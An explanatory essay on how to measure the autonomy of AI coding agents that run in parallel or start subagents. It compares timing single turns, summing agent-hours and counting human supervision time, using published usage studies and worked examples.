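# Counting the autonomy of AI agents that run in parallel or start other agents

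## What it means for one person to run several agents

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools in a loop to carry out a task. Given a bug report, a chatbot replies with advice, while an agent opens the files, runs the tests, edits the code, and keeps testing and editing until the bug is fixed or it needs help. Software engineers were the first to use agents on a large scale. Two widely used coding agents are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

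In 2025 many of the most advanced agents still worked in a single conversation with one person. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) notes that by early 2026 there were systems of many agents that ran for hours on their own. OpenAI similarly wrote in *Introducing the Codex app*, which announced a desktop program for Codex, that the main difficulty had moved from what agents can do to how people direct and supervise them at scale.

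Running several agents at once makes it harder to measure how much AI does without a human watching. A single agent can be timed from when it starts to when it comes back to the person. Several agents each have their own time, so it helps to know exactly what is running and who started it before choosing which times to use.

### Agents, tool calls, turns and threads

There is no generally agreed definition of an agent. Anthropic's working definition is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code or sending messages to other agents. The programmer Simon Willison says an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", which Anthropic considers compatible with its own definition.

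A tool call is one action that an agent takes through software, such as running a command or editing a file. Tool calls vary widely in size. Reading a ten-line file counts as one call, and so does running a ten-minute test suite or starting another agent. Tool calls are still the easiest thing to count, and sometimes the only thing. Many companies build their own agents on Anthropic's models. Anthropic receives the individual requests but cannot reliably tell which ones belong to the same stretch of work, so it analyses that traffic one tool call at a time.

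A turn is the work an agent does between a human input and the point where the agent stops because it has finished, it has a question, or the user interrupted it. A turn can include a hundred tool calls or none. A thread, which Anthropic calls a "session", is a series of turns in one line of conversation and work with an agent. A user can have several threads open at once.

Concurrency is the number of agents active at the same moment, reported either as a peak or as an average over time. Someone who runs four agents for five minutes in the morning and a single agent for the rest of the day has a peak of four but an average barely above one. The peak also depends on what counts as overlap. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of Codex usage from OpenAI and three universities, counts turns in different threads that overlap by at least thirty seconds and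 takes each user's highest figure for the week. The threshold excludes brief overlaps when one agent is finishing as another starts. A user can still have a weekly peak of five after running five agents together only once, for half a minute.

### Two sources of parallelism

Agents run in parallel when a user opens several threads and gives each agent its own task, or when an agent starts other agents. An agent that the user started directly is a top-level agent, and one that another agent started is a subagent.

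The first way resembles handing out jobs to several contractors. Claude Code has a screen for this, agent view, where every new prompt starts a separate background session that keeps running after the user closes the window. Anthropic's *Manage multiple agents with agent view* gives the example of a user who starts a bug fix, a review of a proposed code change and an investigation of an unreliable test, then comes back when a row on the screen shows a question or a result. The Codex app does much the same with threads. According to OpenAI's *Codex app features*, a thread can work directly in the project's folder, on a remote machine, or in a worktree, a separate checkout of the same project that keeps two agents from overwriting each other's edits. In both products, the human divides the work and the agents report back to the human.

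An open thread doesn't always have an agent working in it. Agent view separates sessions that are working from those that need input, are idle or have ended, so a user with twelve rows on the screen may have a concurrency of two. For a session that is waiting on the user, Anthropic displays both the session's age and how long it has been waiting. A session can be two hours old and have spent most of that time waiting for the user's approval.

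The second way is for one agent, called an orchestrator, to split a task, start subagents and combine their results. A model works from a context window, the text it can take in at one time, and long logs and search results bury the instructions that matter. OpenAI's *Subagents* calls this "context pollution". A subagent does the work that produces the logs and search results in its own context window and returns a summary. A sample prompt in OpenAI's setup guide, also titled *Subagents*, asks for a review of a code change on six points, including security and maintainability, with one agent per point. From that single user message, Codex starts six subagents, waits for all of them and writes one combined reply.

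The user sees much less of this work than of work in threads they opened. The orchestrator reads six summaries, and the user reads a summary of those unless they open the subagents' own records. By default, a Claude Code session can run twenty subagents at once, and subagents can start their own, down to three layers below the main conversation. There is no cap on the total number of subagents over a session. Agent view doesn't list subagents as separate rows, so one row can represent anywhere from one to twenty-one running agents.

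Users do not always ask for subagents. In May 2026, Codex started them only when the user explicitly asked. By September, OpenAI also let a project's standing instructions call for delegation, and in ChatGPT Work, another OpenAI product, the model could delegate unasked at the highest setting, Ultra. In Claude Code, the model itself determines when a task fits the description of an available subagent. Other makers also offer subagents, which Willison (2026) described in March 2026 as widely supported in coding agents.

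A parent agent can wait for its subagents or keep working alongside them, and this affects how long each turn lasts. In Claude Code, subagents that the main conversation starts run in the background by default, and their results arrive as an automatic notice in a later turn. The top-level agent may therefore stop while its subagents are still working. The later turn can also begin without human input, so the usual definition of a turn, which starts from a human input, fits this case badly.

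Claude Code also offers scripted workflows. The user describes a large job, such as a migration of 500 files, the model writes a program for it, and the program starts the subagents. Anthropic distinguishes workflows from ordinary subagents by whether the program or the model holds the plan. With ordinary subagents, the model is the orchestrator. It decides turn by turn what to start next, and every result goes into its context window. In a workflow, the program contains the loops and stores the intermediate results, and only the final answer goes back to the model. Depending on the permission settings, the user may see the planned phases and approve the run once, before it starts. No human starts the individual agents, so they are subagents too, even though a program does much of the orchestrator's job.

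A few features are hard to classify as either user-opened threads or subagents. Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel* lists agent teams, an experimental feature in which a lead agent manages several full sessions that share a task list and message one another. These sessions look like threads that a user opened, but they are subagents if the lead started them. Conversely, when a human runs a command that splits off a copy of the current conversation, Anthropic classes the copy as a subagent, and its result returns to the main conversation. Both companies also offer scheduled runs, which a human may have set up weeks earlier.

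The two sources can combine, since each of a user's threads can hold an orchestrator. A count of active agents doesn't separate people who hand out many jobs from people who hand out one job that an agent splits. Detailed logs record the difference. In the records that Anthropic's *Observability with OpenTelemetry* describes, a subagent's tool calls nest under the parent's tool call that started it, so a reader can trace the delegation back to the top-level agent.

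### Autonomy with one agent and with many

Autonomy is the degree to which agents act without human direction or checking. Anthropic uses the word in nearly this sense, and adds that autonomy is a property of a deployment, which consists of the model, the product around it and the way the user supervises it. The same model has much more autonomy when the user leaves it running unattended than when the user approves every command. Direction and checking can also vary independently. A user may write three pages of exact instructions and never look at the result, or give a one-line goal and read every edit.

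The time an agent runs alone is a rough measure of its autonomy, but for a single agent it has one value. Suppose a user gives an instruction at 2:00, the agent stops at 2:40, and nobody intervenes in between. The run lasted forty minutes, which is also the total time that agents worked and the time the user had free for something else.

When several agents run in parallel, elapsed time differs from total working time. Suppose an orchestrator gives four subagents fifteen minutes of work each, and they run side by side. Fifteen minutes pass, but the subagents work for a total of an hour. One agent doing the four jobs in sequence would have run for an hour. Delegating more can therefore make a run look shorter, and Anthropic lists subagents among the factors that reduce turn durations.

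When a user runs several agents in parallel, autonomy is hard to count because the user can't watch them all at once. While the user reads one agent's output, a second agent works unwatched, even though the user is still at the desk and supervising. The second agent is running "alone" if that means nobody is watching it, but not if it means the user has stopped supervising.

Osmani (2026) describes a related confusion in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, an essay on software engineering. Engineers often rate themselves on the programmer Steve Yegge's single ladder, which runs from using no AI to building one's own orchestrator. Osmani argues that this ladder merges how much a person lets one agent do alone with how well that person coordinates many, and therefore rates the two on separate axes. In one failure the essay lists, someone runs dozens of agents, but the agents have little autonomy because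 that person still works out every dependency between them by hand.

The essay relies on experience and argument and has no data of its own. Its second axis also mixes how many agents run with who coordinates them, since it goes from one agent, through several isolated agents, to an orchestrator that draws tasks from a queue. A person with ten threads and a person with one orchestrator and nine subagents may have the same concurrency but do very different amounts of coordinating. The basic distinction is still sound, though, and it means that a count of agents cannot measure their independence.

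### One hour as an example

We can use a hypothetical example to compare ways of counting. A user works from 9:00 to 10:00 and starts three top-level agents, A, B and C, each in its own thread. At 9:20, agent A starts three subagents and waits for their results.

| Agent | Started by | Time | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | the user | 9:00 to 10:00, waiting from 9:20 to 9:40 | 10 ordinary calls, and 3 that each start a subagent |
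| A's three subagents | agent A | 9:20 to 9:40 | 30 each |
| B | the user | 9:05 to 9:45 | 50 |
| C | the user | 9:10 to 9:40 | 20 |

Over the hour the user spends twelve minutes in all giving instructions and reading what the agents produced.

People who equate autonomy with the length of a single run would measure the work done without a human watching by the longest run, which is agent A's. They would leave out B and C, and the subagents would appear only as a wait in the middle of A's hour.

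Others hold that all agent time should be added up. They would count every agent in the table, including subagents, and would have to decide whether A was active while it waited.

Supporters of the third view would measure the human's time. They would start with the twelve minutes and ask how much agent work the user set in motion in each one, and how much of that work the user had time to check.

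## The view that autonomy is the length of a single run

The simplest way to measure an agent's autonomy is to time how long it works before it stops. A product's logs record when every turn starts and ends, so a company can time millions of turns without asking users anything or guessing whether they were reading along or doing something else.

The length of a turn matters for safety too, because an agent builds on its own earlier steps. If it misreads the request in the first minute and runs for forty more, it spends those forty minutes on the wrong thing unless someone steps in.

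Some evidence suggests that longer runs go with more independence, though it measures length in actions rather than minutes. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, in which each prompt led to about ten actions on average and sometimes to more than a hundred. A model attributed each decision in the sessions to the user or to Claude. Claude took about eight actions per turn when users made over 80% of the decisions about how to carry out the work, and about sixteen when Claude made over 80% of the decisions about what to do.

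Still, a turn is a period in which no human stopped the agent, even if someone could have. Claude Code users can interrupt at any moment, and by default they must approve each action. Under Anthropic's definition, approvals don't end a turn, so someone who sits at the screen approving commands for twenty minutes could produce a single twenty-minute turn.

Users can also correct an agent without ending its turn. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) released logs of 43 developers' work with Claude Code and Codex. When a developer sent a message while the agent was working, the software delivered it with the next tool result, and the run continued. A forty-minute run in such logs may contain several human corrections.

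### How long agents run in practice

The best-known figures come from Anthropic's February 2026 study, which timed interactive Claude Code turns from when Claude starts working to when it stops. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was also fairly stable.

The change was in the longest turns. In Anthropic's data, the seven-day rolling average of the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic focuses on these turns because they reflect the most ambitious uses of the product.

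The rise was smooth, with no jump when a new model came out. Anthropic infers that better models can't fully explain it, and suggests that experienced users came to trust the agent more, gave it harder tasks and benefited from improvements to the product. At Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic concludes that models could handle more autonomy than people were giving them.

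Anthropic cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of the tasks that take a human nearly five hours. The gap between five hours and 45 minutes doesn't show unused capacity, because METR's figure is the time a person would need for the task, while the 45 minutes is the length of the model's turn. A model might do five hours of human work in twenty minutes, so it can complete a large task in a short turn.

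From mid-January the 99.9th percentile fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests this may be because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and because people came back from the holidays to more tightly defined work. New users can lower a percentile even if nobody shortens a run. Suppose users make a million turns a week, and a thousand of them last more than 45 minutes. The 99.9th percentile is then 45 minutes. If new users add another million turns, all of them short, the top one in a thousand is now two thousand turns, and half of those last 45 minutes or less, so the percentile drops. The earlier rise is more impressive for the same reason, since the user base was growing then too.

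Other data also show many short turns and a few very long ones. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to share their logs. The 99.9th-percentile turn lasted almost an hour. The data contain about 229,000 prompts, so only about 230 turns were longer, and the developers were early adopters. Zhu and colleagues report an average of 4.3 minutes per request, far above Anthropic's median, but a few long runs can pull up an average. Half of their requests needed two tool calls or fewer.

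Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, a company study of Claude Code logs, reports longer turns at the top end, with a 99.9th percentile of 94 minutes and a median of one minute. These figures partly reflect its method. The study measures in whole minutes and adds one to the difference between start and end, so the shortest turn it can record is one minute. It also includes idle gaps. One agent in its sample ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process to finish. Another ran a scheduled check every ten minutes that produced no output.

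Jellyfish Research also credits a new model, Opus 4.7, with longer runs. Its 99.9th percentile run length rose above 150 minutes in the first weeks and then settled near 90. The previous model, Opus 4.6, had stayed between about 70 and 100 minutes, so the lasting effect looks small.

Time spent waiting is a general problem for this measure. Zhu and colleagues found that only 4% of tool calls took longer than a minute, but these calls accounted for 85% of all the time spent on tool calls. According to the project's public site, SyFI Trace Atlas, a request's duration includes waits for tools but excludes the wait for the human's next message. This is useful for measuring how long the user waited for an answer. It is less useful for judging how much the agent did, because an hour of waiting for tests counts the same as an hour of editing files.

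Speed also distorts the comparison. Anthropic sells a fast mode in which one of its models writes output 2.5 times as quickly. A turn that consisted only of writing would take twenty minutes instead of fifty, even if the agent did the same work and people watched it just as closely.

### Counting single tool calls

Anthropic can't time the turns of agents that other companies build on its models, so it looks at single tool calls instead. For the February study, it drew a random sample of 998,481 calls from its public API, the interface through which those companies' software sends requests. Claude rated each call's risk and autonomy from 1 to 10, using the instructions and conversation that came before it. A low autonomy score meant the agent seemed to be following explicit human instructions.

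Software engineering made up nearly half of the calls. About 80% came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% seemed to have a human involved in some way. Human involvement was less common in complex work, at 67% of calls, compared with 87% for the simplest tasks. Only 0.8% of calls looked irreversible. Anthropic's checks showed that Claude sometimes labeled calls as having human involvement when they had none, so the true level is probably lower. Anthropic also treats the autonomy scores as a way to compare calls, not as exact measurements.

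By counting single calls, Anthropic avoids having to guess how its customers design their agents. A call counts once whether it comes from a lone agent or from one of fifty subagents, so the data includes parallel work that timing turns can miss. Counting calls also suits some risks better than counting minutes. For example, an agent can send a damaging email in the first minute of a run, in which case the length of the run matters little.

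The drawback is that Anthropic can't tell whether two hundred file edits came from one long unattended run or from two hundred short ones with a person checking in between. A measure of autonomy is supposed to capture that difference. A person may also have reviewed a seemingly independent call later, where Anthropic couldn't see it.

Random sampling of calls also gives more weight to agents that make more calls. Suppose one company's agent does ten coding tasks with two hundred calls each, and another company's agent answers a thousand customer questions with two calls each. Both agents make two thousand calls, so they have the same weight in the sample, although the second handles a hundred times as many tasks. In the example hour from the previous section, agent A's three subagents made 90 of the 173 tool calls. If all the agents had run on the public API, just over half of a random sample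 would come from those subagents, and Anthropic could not reliably connect their calls to agent A.

The percentages above therefore describe the volume of agent activity. They don't mean that 73% of agents, or 73% of runs, had a human involved.

### Why subagents make a run look shorter

The main objection to timing turns, which Anthropic concedes, is that subagents shorten them. Two standard concepts from parallel computing, the study of how to divide a calculation among several processors, show how large the effect can be. Total work is the time one processor would need to do the whole calculation. The critical path is the longest chain of steps that must be done in order, and it sets the shortest possible elapsed time, however many processors are available.

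Suppose an agent spends 20 minutes reading a program and planning a change. The change has four independent parts, each of which takes an agent 25 minutes. The total work is 20 + 4 × 25 = 120 agent-minutes. The critical path is 20 + 25 = 45 minutes, because each part has to wait for the plan but not for the other parts.

| Agents that can work on the parts at once | Length of the turn | Total work |
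|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 minutes | 120 agent-minutes |
| 2 | 70 minutes | 120 agent-minutes |
| 4 | 45 minutes | 120 agent-minutes |
| 8 | 45 minutes | 120 agent-minutes |

If the user looks at nothing until the turn ends, 120 agent-minutes of work go unsupervised in every row. But the turn with four agents is more than 60% shorter than the turn with one. Someone who tracked only turn durations would conclude that the user had become much more cautious, and would rank the four-agent run as less autonomous than an ordinary 50-minute run by a single agent.

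Total work divided by the critical path gives the average parallelism, here 120/45, or about 2.7. Running agents in parallel can speed up the job by at most this factor. The average is lower than the peak of four because only one agent is busy during the first 20 minutes. Going from four agents to eight would not make the job faster, since there are only four parts to hand out.

Researchers already calculate similar quantities for agents. *SwarmBench* (2026), a test of how well models manage groups of subagents, compares a run's elapsed time with the total duration of its model and tool calls, which is roughly how long the run would have taken in sequence. It also reports the average number of subagents running while at least one is active. By that method the example scores 4 instead of 2.7, because the planning phase isn't counted.

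The example leaves out the extra work that real delegation involves. An orchestrator has to write instructions and read reports, and the subagents may each read the same files. Total work then goes up as the turn gets shorter, which makes the length of the turn even more misleading.

*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) compared coding agents that built whole software projects with and without subagents. With GPT-6.1 Sol, a single agent worked longer before stopping than the runs with subagents did. On one hard task, rebuilding a database tool, the single agent passed 88% of the hidden tests, and subagents added only two percentage points. The single agent looks more autonomous if autonomy is measured by run length, though the results were nearly the same. Parallel work may not be the only cause of the difference in run length, since the study suggests that newer models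 are also better at persisting on long tasks.

Agents delegate often enough for this to matter in usage data. Baumann and colleagues found that the agent delegated at least one task to a subagent in 48% of Claude Code sessions. The share of sessions with noticeably shorter turns must be smaller, because a parent agent that starts one subagent and waits for it saves no time. Wider use of subagents could still have contributed to the dip that Anthropic saw after mid-January, but turn durations alone can't confirm or rule this out.

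Background work raises a further problem, because a top-level agent in Claude Code can stop while its subagents are still running. Anthropic doesn't explain in the main text of the February study how it times such a turn. If it times only the top-level agent, the measurement leaves out whatever the subagents do afterwards.

One response is to sum the running time of every agent, as Johnston and colleagues do for each user's Codex turns. Another is to keep measuring the longest chain of work and state what that measure leaves out.

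### Critical steps

The Kimi Team took the second approach in *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the technical report on a model trained to manage subagents. Their measure, critical steps, is a critical path that counts agents' steps instead of minutes. It treats a run as a series of stages. In each stage the main agent either uses a tool itself or starts a group of subagents and waits for them:

$$C = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left( m_t + \max_i s_{t,i} \right)$$

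Here $C$ is the number of critical steps, $T$ is the number of stages, and $m_t$ is the number of steps the main agent takes in stage $t$, usually one. Subagent $i$ takes $s_{t,i}$ steps in that stage. The second term is the largest number of steps any subagent takes in the stage, or zero if there are no subagents. The formula takes the maximum rather than the sum because the stage can't end until the slowest subagent has finished.

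Suppose the main agent makes ten tool calls, starts four subagents that take 30 steps each, and then makes two more calls to combine the results. The critical steps are 10 + (1 + 30) + 2 = 43, while the agents take 133 steps in total. If the main agent divides the same work unevenly, so that one subagent takes 90 steps and the others take 10 each, the total is still 133 but the critical steps rise to 103. Adding a fifth subagent that starts with the others and takes 10 steps would then raise the total to 143 and leave the critical steps at 103.

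The Kimi Team used the measure to limit how long a run could be during training and evaluation. Under a limit on critical steps, the model can fit more work into a run by dividing the work evenly, whereas it would gain nothing from working in parallel under a limit on total steps. In tests that required searching many sources, the trained system answered up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent, and its accuracy score rose from 72.8% to 79.0%.

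Critical steps were designed to measure speed. When used to measure autonomy, they fail to count the extra work that agents do in parallel, as turn duration does. A developer who trains a model to reduce critical steps is training it to finish the same work in shorter turns. As such training spreads, turn durations could fall even as agents do more between human messages.

The measure also counts every step equally, however long it takes. In the logs of Zhu and colleagues, a few slow tool calls take up most of the tool time, so the subagent with the most steps may not be the one that finishes last. The formula also assumes that the main agent waits for each group of subagents, so it doesn't fit products in which the main agent keeps working while they run.

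A later paper, *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026), applies the same idea to agents that do online research. It warns that redundant subagents can inflate the apparent gain from parallel work, so it reports that gain alongside answer quality and how much text the models process in total. In the four-part change example, a second set of four subagents that repeated the same work would raise the total to 220 agent-minutes. The critical path would stay at 45 minutes, so the average parallelism would rise from 2.7 to 4.9 even though the agents achieved nothing more.

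### How long an error can go uncorrected

Defenders of turn duration can accept that it misses parallel work and still argue that it measures something important, because an error can only grow for as long as agents keep building on it. If the plan for the four-part change contains a mistake from the start, the user can correct it after about 45 minutes when the parts run in parallel, but it may last for two hours when a single agent does them in sequence. That difference matters to someone worried about an agent leaking data or running up a bill, and adding up agent time would hide it.

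The reply is right about how long an error lasts, but not about how much work depends on it. In both versions of the example, 100 agent-minutes of work follow the faulty plan. Running in parallel even makes it harder to limit the damage by checking early. A user who checks after 45 minutes finds one finished part to redo in the sequential run and four in the parallel run.

The measure also depends on the work ending when the turn does, but background subagents can keep working after that. A bigger gap is non-interactive use, in which no person is in the conversation. Anthropic left this use out of its June study and described it as a substantial share of activity.

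Finally, the user can correct the agent when a turn ends but may not do so right away, especially if they are running several agents. In the example hour, agent B's turn lasts forty minutes, from 9:05 to 9:45. If the user is busy with the other agents and first looks at B's work at 10:00, a mistake B made in its first minute has gone uncorrected for almost 55 minutes.

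## The view that all agent time should be added up

People who favour adding up agent time argue that only the sum measures how much agent activity took place. If ten agents each work for an hour, the total is ten hours, although the longest run is one hour and the user may have spent five minutes writing instructions. The usual unit is the agent-hour, which is one agent active for one hour.

Adding up all agent time avoids the main fault in timing single runs. In the four-part programming job described earlier, the total stayed at 120 agent-minutes even when using more agents shortened the turn. The total also includes work that background subagents do after the top-level agent has stopped, as long as the logs record it.

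Total agent time has a simple relation to concurrency. If $n(t)$ is the number of agents active at time $t$, the total $H$ over a period of length $T$ is

$$H = \int_0^T n(t)\,dt = T\,\bar{n}$$

where $\bar{n}$ is the average concurrency. Eight agent-hours in an eight-hour day means an average of one active agent. That could be one agent working all day, or eight agents working for the first hour and then stopping.

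Safety is another reason to add up the hours. Risk analysts often count accidents per unit of exposure, such as road deaths per mile driven, and nobody can estimate an hourly rate for agents without counting their hours. Suppose, for illustration, that agents do something harmful once in every 10,000 hours of activity. A company whose staff run 2,500 agent-hours a day should expect one such event every four days, and one whose staff run 25,000 should expect two or three a day, even if the typical turn is equally long at both. In practice the rate would vary, since an agent that searches files can do less damage than one that can deploy software.

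Johnston and colleagues give a more general reason. They expect counts of users, chats and messages to become less informative as people delegate longer tasks, and they say future research may need to track things such as runtime and concurrency.

### How to add up an agent's time

The June 2026 study by Johnston and colleagues shows how this works in practice. During a turn, Codex sends many requests to the model. The study adds up the time taken by completed requests and includes gaps of up to 30 minutes between responses, which an agent may spend running tests, for example. It excludes longer gaps because the agent was often paused or waiting for the user.

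The study assigns each turn to the user who started it and the calendar day when it began. If a turn starts at 11 p.m. and runs until 5 a.m., all six hours count towards the first day. When a user's turns overlap, the study adds their durations together, so a person can have more than 24 hours of agent time in a day. The study excludes non-interactive turns, such as those run by a batch script. It also excludes accounts that were inactive on the day, so its median describes only people who used Codex that day.

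The 30-minute limit matters a great deal for agents that mostly wait. Suppose an agent monitors a long computation within a single turn and checks on it every 25 minutes. Every gap counts, so the agent adds 24 hours to the total for each day it runs, although it may be busy for only a few minutes. If it checks every 35 minutes, none of the gaps count, and it adds only those few minutes. Some time spent waiting for humans would also seem to count. If a user takes 20 minutes to approve a command mid-turn, the gap looks the same as one caused by a slow test.

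Leaving out batch scripts has the opposite effect, since it removes some of the work that people are least likely to be watching.

In the example hour from the first section, these rules give 60 minutes for agent A, 40 for B and 30 for C, or about 2.2 agent-hours. A's twenty-minute wait counts because it is under the limit. A's three subagents worked for another 60 minutes in total, but it is unclear whether their turns would count, because Johnston and colleagues credit users with the turns "they initiate".

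### How much agent time people use

On June 11, 2026, the median OpenAI employee had Codex turns running for 2.5 hours. Employees at the 99th percentile had recently averaged about 71 hours a day, a total that a measure based on single runs could not show. It is equivalent to roughly three agents running around the clock, or nine throughout an eight-hour workday. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), a shorter post that accompanied the study, reports that these users regularly exceed 60 hours a day across several parallel agents.

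The heaviest use was also growing quickly. At OpenAI, the 99th percentile had risen by nearly 88% since April 7, which implies that it started at about 38 hours. Lower percentiles grew by a larger percentage but gained fewer hours. Johnston and colleagues report much less agent time outside the company. The 99th percentile rose by about 25% among organizational users, whose accounts come through an employer's plan, and by about 50% among individual users on personal plans. The median outside user still ran Codex only now and then during the day.

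OpenAI's staff are far from typical. They have no limit on how much AI they use, and the company trains them and encourages them to share what works. Johnston and colleagues present them as a sign of how people elsewhere may use AI once they have the same access and support.

The gap between OpenAI and other users is just as clear in how many agents people run at once. In the week before June 11, 67.4% of organizational users and 63.9% of individual users never had overlapping turns in different threads. Most of the rest had at most two running at once. At OpenAI, 10.7% never had overlapping turns, and 28.6% had five or more running at some point.

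These peaks make parallel work look more constant than it was. Almost nine in ten OpenAI users ran agents in parallel that week, but the median employee's 2.5 agent-hours in an eight-hour workday average only 0.3 agents running at a time. That employee therefore had no agent running for at least five and a half of those hours.

### More agent time than human time

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* compared agent runtime with human working time in the company's research organization. By mid-August, agents there were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labor, counting a workday as eight hours. Before June, total agent runtime had been lower than total human labor.

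Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, converts the ratio into 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human workday. That could be about one agent per person running around the clock, or about three running only during office hours. The ratio is the same in both cases, but supervision differs a lot because an agent running around the clock does most of its work while the person is away.

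OpenAI also doesn't say how it treats weekends. If the total includes them, the 124 agent-hours for a five-day working week are spread over 168 hours, which averages about three quarters of an agent running around the clock.

Some readers took the ratio to measure more than running time. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes it as more than three days of "research output" for each day that human researchers work. OpenAI's own word is "effort", and Jungco rightly notes that the figure does not establish a productivity gain. OpenAI's units make the misreading easy, because "workday" normally suggests a day's worth of human work. The company also repeats the figure in *The work now within reach*, an essay on the business value of AI, in a passage about how better models make more work worth doing.

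It would be equally wrong to compare the 24.8 hours with the 2.5 hours from June and conclude that agent time grew tenfold in two months. The June figure is a median for the whole company, while the August figure is an average for the research organization, which uses agents especially heavily. By June, the median researcher was already producing 56 times as much AI output as in November 2025, compared with 27 times for the median engineer and 13 times for the median member of the legal team. Still, the research organization's own ratio at least tripled in under three months, from below 1 to 3.1.

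### What raises the ratio

A slower model takes longer to do the same work, which raises the number of agent-hours just as it lengthens a single turn. If every agent in OpenAI's research organization spent all its time writing and wrote 2.5 times as fast, as in Anthropic's fast mode, the ratio would fall from 3.1 to 1.24 with no change in the work.

Concurrency can rise even if people aren't delegating more, because it also depends on how long tasks take. Average concurrency equals the rate at which tasks start multiplied by their average duration, a standard result in queueing theory called Little's law. A user who starts six ten-minute tasks an hour has an average of one agent running. If a new model takes thirty minutes for each of the same tasks, the average rises to three and total agent time triples. To tell the two causes apart, OpenAI would need to publish how many tasks researchers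 start and how long those tasks last.

A change of model may well have affected the August figure. *Research acceleration* (Willison, 2026), a note on OpenAI's post, describes a chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on agents stayed at around $150 to $165 from June into July, then rose to about $600 by late August. Willison guesses that employees had just gained access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, part of the increase in agent time could have come from the model working at a different pace or for longer on each task. People may also have given the better model more to do, which would be a real increase in delegation.

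Waiting can also raise the ratio. OpenAI reports notable growth in the use of agents to monitor runs, the long computations that train and test models. Such an agent may spend most of its time waiting for the next result. OpenAI doesn't say whether its September figure follows the 30-minute rule from June. If it does, frequent checks on long computations could add many agent-hours even if the agents do little work.

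### Whether the ratio includes subagents

Jungco, relying on a report from the outlet MLQ, writes that the 3.1 figure includes subagents, but OpenAI does not say so. In its post, OpenAI mentions subagents only when discussing a different measure, the number of researchers with highly concurrent workflows. It says "these figures" include the daily peaks of both the agents that users start and the subagents created downstream. The 3.1 ratio may well come from the same logs and follow the same rule.

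Whether OpenAI counts subagents could change the ratio considerably. In the example hour, A's subagents add 60 minutes to the 130 minutes from the three threads, an increase of 46%. If subagents count, the ratio also depends on whether OpenAI counts the time the parent agent spends waiting for them.

The June study and the September post measure concurrency too differently for their figures to form a trend. The post counts subagents as well as separate threads, takes daily instead of weekly peaks, and covers only researchers instead of the whole company. The user in the example hour peaks at three by the study's method and at five by the post's, or six if agent A counts as active while it waits. A researcher could therefore move into the "four or more" group without opening another thread, just because Codex began to split tasks more often.

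OpenAI uses four or more agents as its example of a highly concurrent workflow and reports that a growing number of researchers run that many. Some commentary on the September post claimed that the typical researcher ran four agents in parallel, but OpenAI doesn't give four as the typical number.

### The average researcher and the typical one

The ratio is an average over the whole research organization. If $a_i$ is the number of agent-hours that person $i$ sets in motion in a workday, and there are $N$ people, then

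$$R = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i}{8N}$$

A few heavy users can greatly increase this ratio. Suppose ten of 100 researchers each run 200 agent-hours a day and the other ninety each run about 5.3. The total is 2,480 agent-hours and the ratio is 3.1, the same as OpenAI's. Yet ninety of the researchers run fewer agent-hours than the hours they work themselves.

OpenAI hasn't published how agent-hours vary between researchers, but its spending figures suggest that the real distribution is also very uneven. By mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the API prices OpenAI charges outside developers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Kahn takes this gap of more than tenfold to mean that a few people are comfortable running many agents while most use them sparingly. Long prompts or an expensive model can also raise spending, so it isn't a direct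 measure of agent time. The company-wide figures from June do measure time, and they put the 99th percentile at 28 times the median.

A median of $600 a day is unlikely with very light use, so the typical researcher probably runs agents for longer than the ninety people in the invented example. But we still can't tell from the average whether that researcher runs one agent-workday a day or three.

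OpenAI also uses "researcher" broadly, for any member of its research organization, including people who build infrastructure, manage projects or support the work in other ways. The effect on the ratio is unclear, because managers may run few agents and infrastructure engineers may run many. OpenAI says its data cover most, but not all, of its coding agent use, so including the missing use should make the ratio somewhat higher.

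### Figures since September

OpenAI published a second report, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), on November 18. According to a news summary of that report, The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), daily runtime had reached an average of 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher, again counting eight hours as a workday.

| | September post | November report |
|---|---|---|
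| Agent-workdays per person per day | 3.1 | 5.7 |
| The same in agent-hours | 24.8 | 45.6 |
| Equivalent number of agents running around the clock | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Median researcher's daily use at API prices | over $600 | $2,400 |

The summary calls the 5.7 figure an elevenfold increase but doesn't give the starting date. Dividing 5.7 by 11 gives a starting value of about half an agent-workday, which fits OpenAI's earlier statement that, until June, agents ran for less time than people worked.

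More than two thirds of researchers now had an average daily peak of at least four agents. The claim that the typical researcher runs four agents had therefore become true of peak use, though a peak may last only a few minutes.

Spending seems to have grown faster than agent time. The median researcher's daily use rose roughly fourfold, from over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October, while average runtime rose by about 84%. The comparison is loose because it sets a median against an average. A move to more expensive models, or agents processing more text per hour, could explain a gap of this size. *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, finds that the value of researchers' agent use at API prices grew at about the same pace as the median researcher's spending. The doubling in the title refers to this dollar value,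 and agent-hours have grown more slowly.

The heaviest users remained far ahead of everyone else. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that top researchers' use had reached $23,000 a day, nearly ten times the October median.

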